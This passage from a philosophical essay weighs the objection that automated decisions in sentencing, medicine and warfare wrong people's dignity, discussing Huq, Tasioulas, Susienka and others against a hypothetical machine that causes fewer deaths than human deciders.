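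Sparks and Jayaram's argument is a serious challenge to the argument from mercy. A prisoner who can hope that a guard will spare him must also fear the guard, flatter him and watch his moods. But an autonomous weapon would not meet their conditions, because the soldiers it attacks did not elect the government that launched it and cannot contest its choice of target. Sparks and Jayaram therefore make a much better case for automating decisions among fellow citizens than for automating war.

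The capital cases are the main difficulty for anyone who thinks the dignity objection proves too much. Nevada wronged Raymond Shuman by denying him a hearing, even if the hearing would have ended in the same sentence. Critics who think only results matter have to deny this, and those who accept it concede that a process can wrong someone whatever its result, as defenders of the dignity objection believe.

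Huq's argument also covers less than critics need. He excludes decisions with an ethical element, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine", and says that removing people from drone strikes raises difficult ethical issues. He wrote before language models could discuss the ethics of a case at length, so he might set that limit differently today.

He also treats the hijacked-aircraft ruling as a source for the right to an individualised decision, and replies that evidence about a group can be as good as evidence about a person. This reply misses the passengers' complaint, because the minister would have wronged them by giving the order even with complete knowledge of each of them.

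### Condemning the practices as well

A defender of the objection can grant that accepted practices share the features of machine decisions and conclude that these practices are wrong too. Mandatory death sentences are a precedent, since they were once normal and courts in several countries now reject them.

Cen and Raghavan describe the legal scholar William Berry's proposal to require individual sentencing for every felony in the United States. Someone with a conviction can lose the vote, a home and many job opportunities long after prison, so Berry thinks a sentence should never follow automatically from the type of crime. He adds that mandatory sentences move discretion from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges in secret and answer to almost nobody. With a machine, discretion could similarly pass to the people who enter the data.

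A right to a human decision rules out more human decisions as its demands increase. According to a talk summary on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, the right may give us "considerably more than we bargained for". One justification discussed in the talk is the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons. An official who stamps forms without reading them does not meet that standard, and neither did the Israeli officers who, according to +972 Magazine, often spent about 20 seconds on a suspect.

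Courts are already short of time for hearings. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A defendant who waits years in jail for a careful judge might prefer a quick and accurate computer. Health services have the same problem, because the money for more hearings would have to come from patient treatment.

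Condemning existing practices also weakens the case for keeping people in charge. Suppose the human deciders who wrongly kill 100 people a year follow a formula and allow no exceptions. If that wrongs people as much as a machine would, the two options differ mainly in the number of deaths, and the machine causes 60 fewer. The possibility that people could learn to decide better is a reason to reform human decisions, but not much of a reason to reject the machine in the meantime.

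### A narrower objection

Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One hurries between enslaved patients and prescribes without explanation. The other treats free people, asks them about their illness, explains it, and gives no treatment without consent. Even if both cured equally many patients, the second would still treat patients better. But the first doctor is human too, so someone can care about how a decision is made without objecting to machines as such.

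Tasioulas is replying to legal scholars who evaluate AI judges by their output. Eugene Volokh, for example, would in principle let a machine replace human judges if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as theirs. Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule, which requires only the right result, from complying with it, which requires being guided by the rule. A referee who awards a penalty on a coin toss and happens to be right has conformed to the rule without complying with it. Tasioulas argues that writers like Volokh neglect whether a decider can explain a decision, answer for it and stand in a reciprocal relationship with the person judged. He does not think this rules out machine judges in every context.

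Susienka's argument is closer to the one complaint that depended on a machine making the decision. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. She thinks somebody has to "bear the moral weight" when a judge imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses a life-saving treatment. This is more than being answerable for mistakes, because it applies even when the decision is right. She believes outsourcing such decisions also degrades the people who used to make them, by weakening their sense of responsibility for one another.

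Some of her supporting claims are overstated. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but a patient who learns that 90% of similar patients survive an operation has learned something useful. Schauer's point about juries applies here too, since human judges also generalise.

A better version of this worry is that the evidence may not depend on the person at all. Huq discusses an example in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees a blue screen has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been another colour, while someone who relies only on the nine-tenths figure does not. If nine out of ten men who visit a house are fighters and a weapon kills the next visitor on that basis, it would have killed him even if he were not a fighter. Huq thinks the difference matters for blame and deterrence but not for prediction,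 and he notes that a machine can also use individual evidence. A human sniper ordered to shoot every visitor would be relying on the same poor evidence as the weapon.

Susienka's argument also applies more clearly to computed hospital waiting lists than to killer robots, although most people find the robots more disturbing. She bases it on the duties that doctors have to patients, judges to defendants and citizens to one another, and says that weapons and self-driving cars need a separate inquiry. Soldiers have no comparable duty of care towards the enemies they are trying to kill.

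A person may be able to bear the weight of a choice without having made it. Martin's doctor could study a computed result, conclude that it was right, tell his family in person and stay to answer their questions. Susienka doubts that this would work well in practice, because people under pressure tend to go along with a machine. She quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that human overseers can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. These risks are a good reason to give doctors time and real authority, but they do not show that doctors could never take responsibility for a computed decision.

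Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, respond to the claim that human judgment is so bad that machines must be an improvement. They argue that this comparison leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Even if they are right, someone still has to say how many lives those considerations are worth. Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes decide, all things considered, that AI is its best option, and she would let people choose an AI judge if they have reason to fear a biased human one.

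In a hospital, respecting her concern might take an hour of a doctor's time. In the invented case, if human review brought back all the human errors, 60 more people would die each year. Someone could think that Martin's family is owed that hour and still choose the machine to prevent those 60 deaths.
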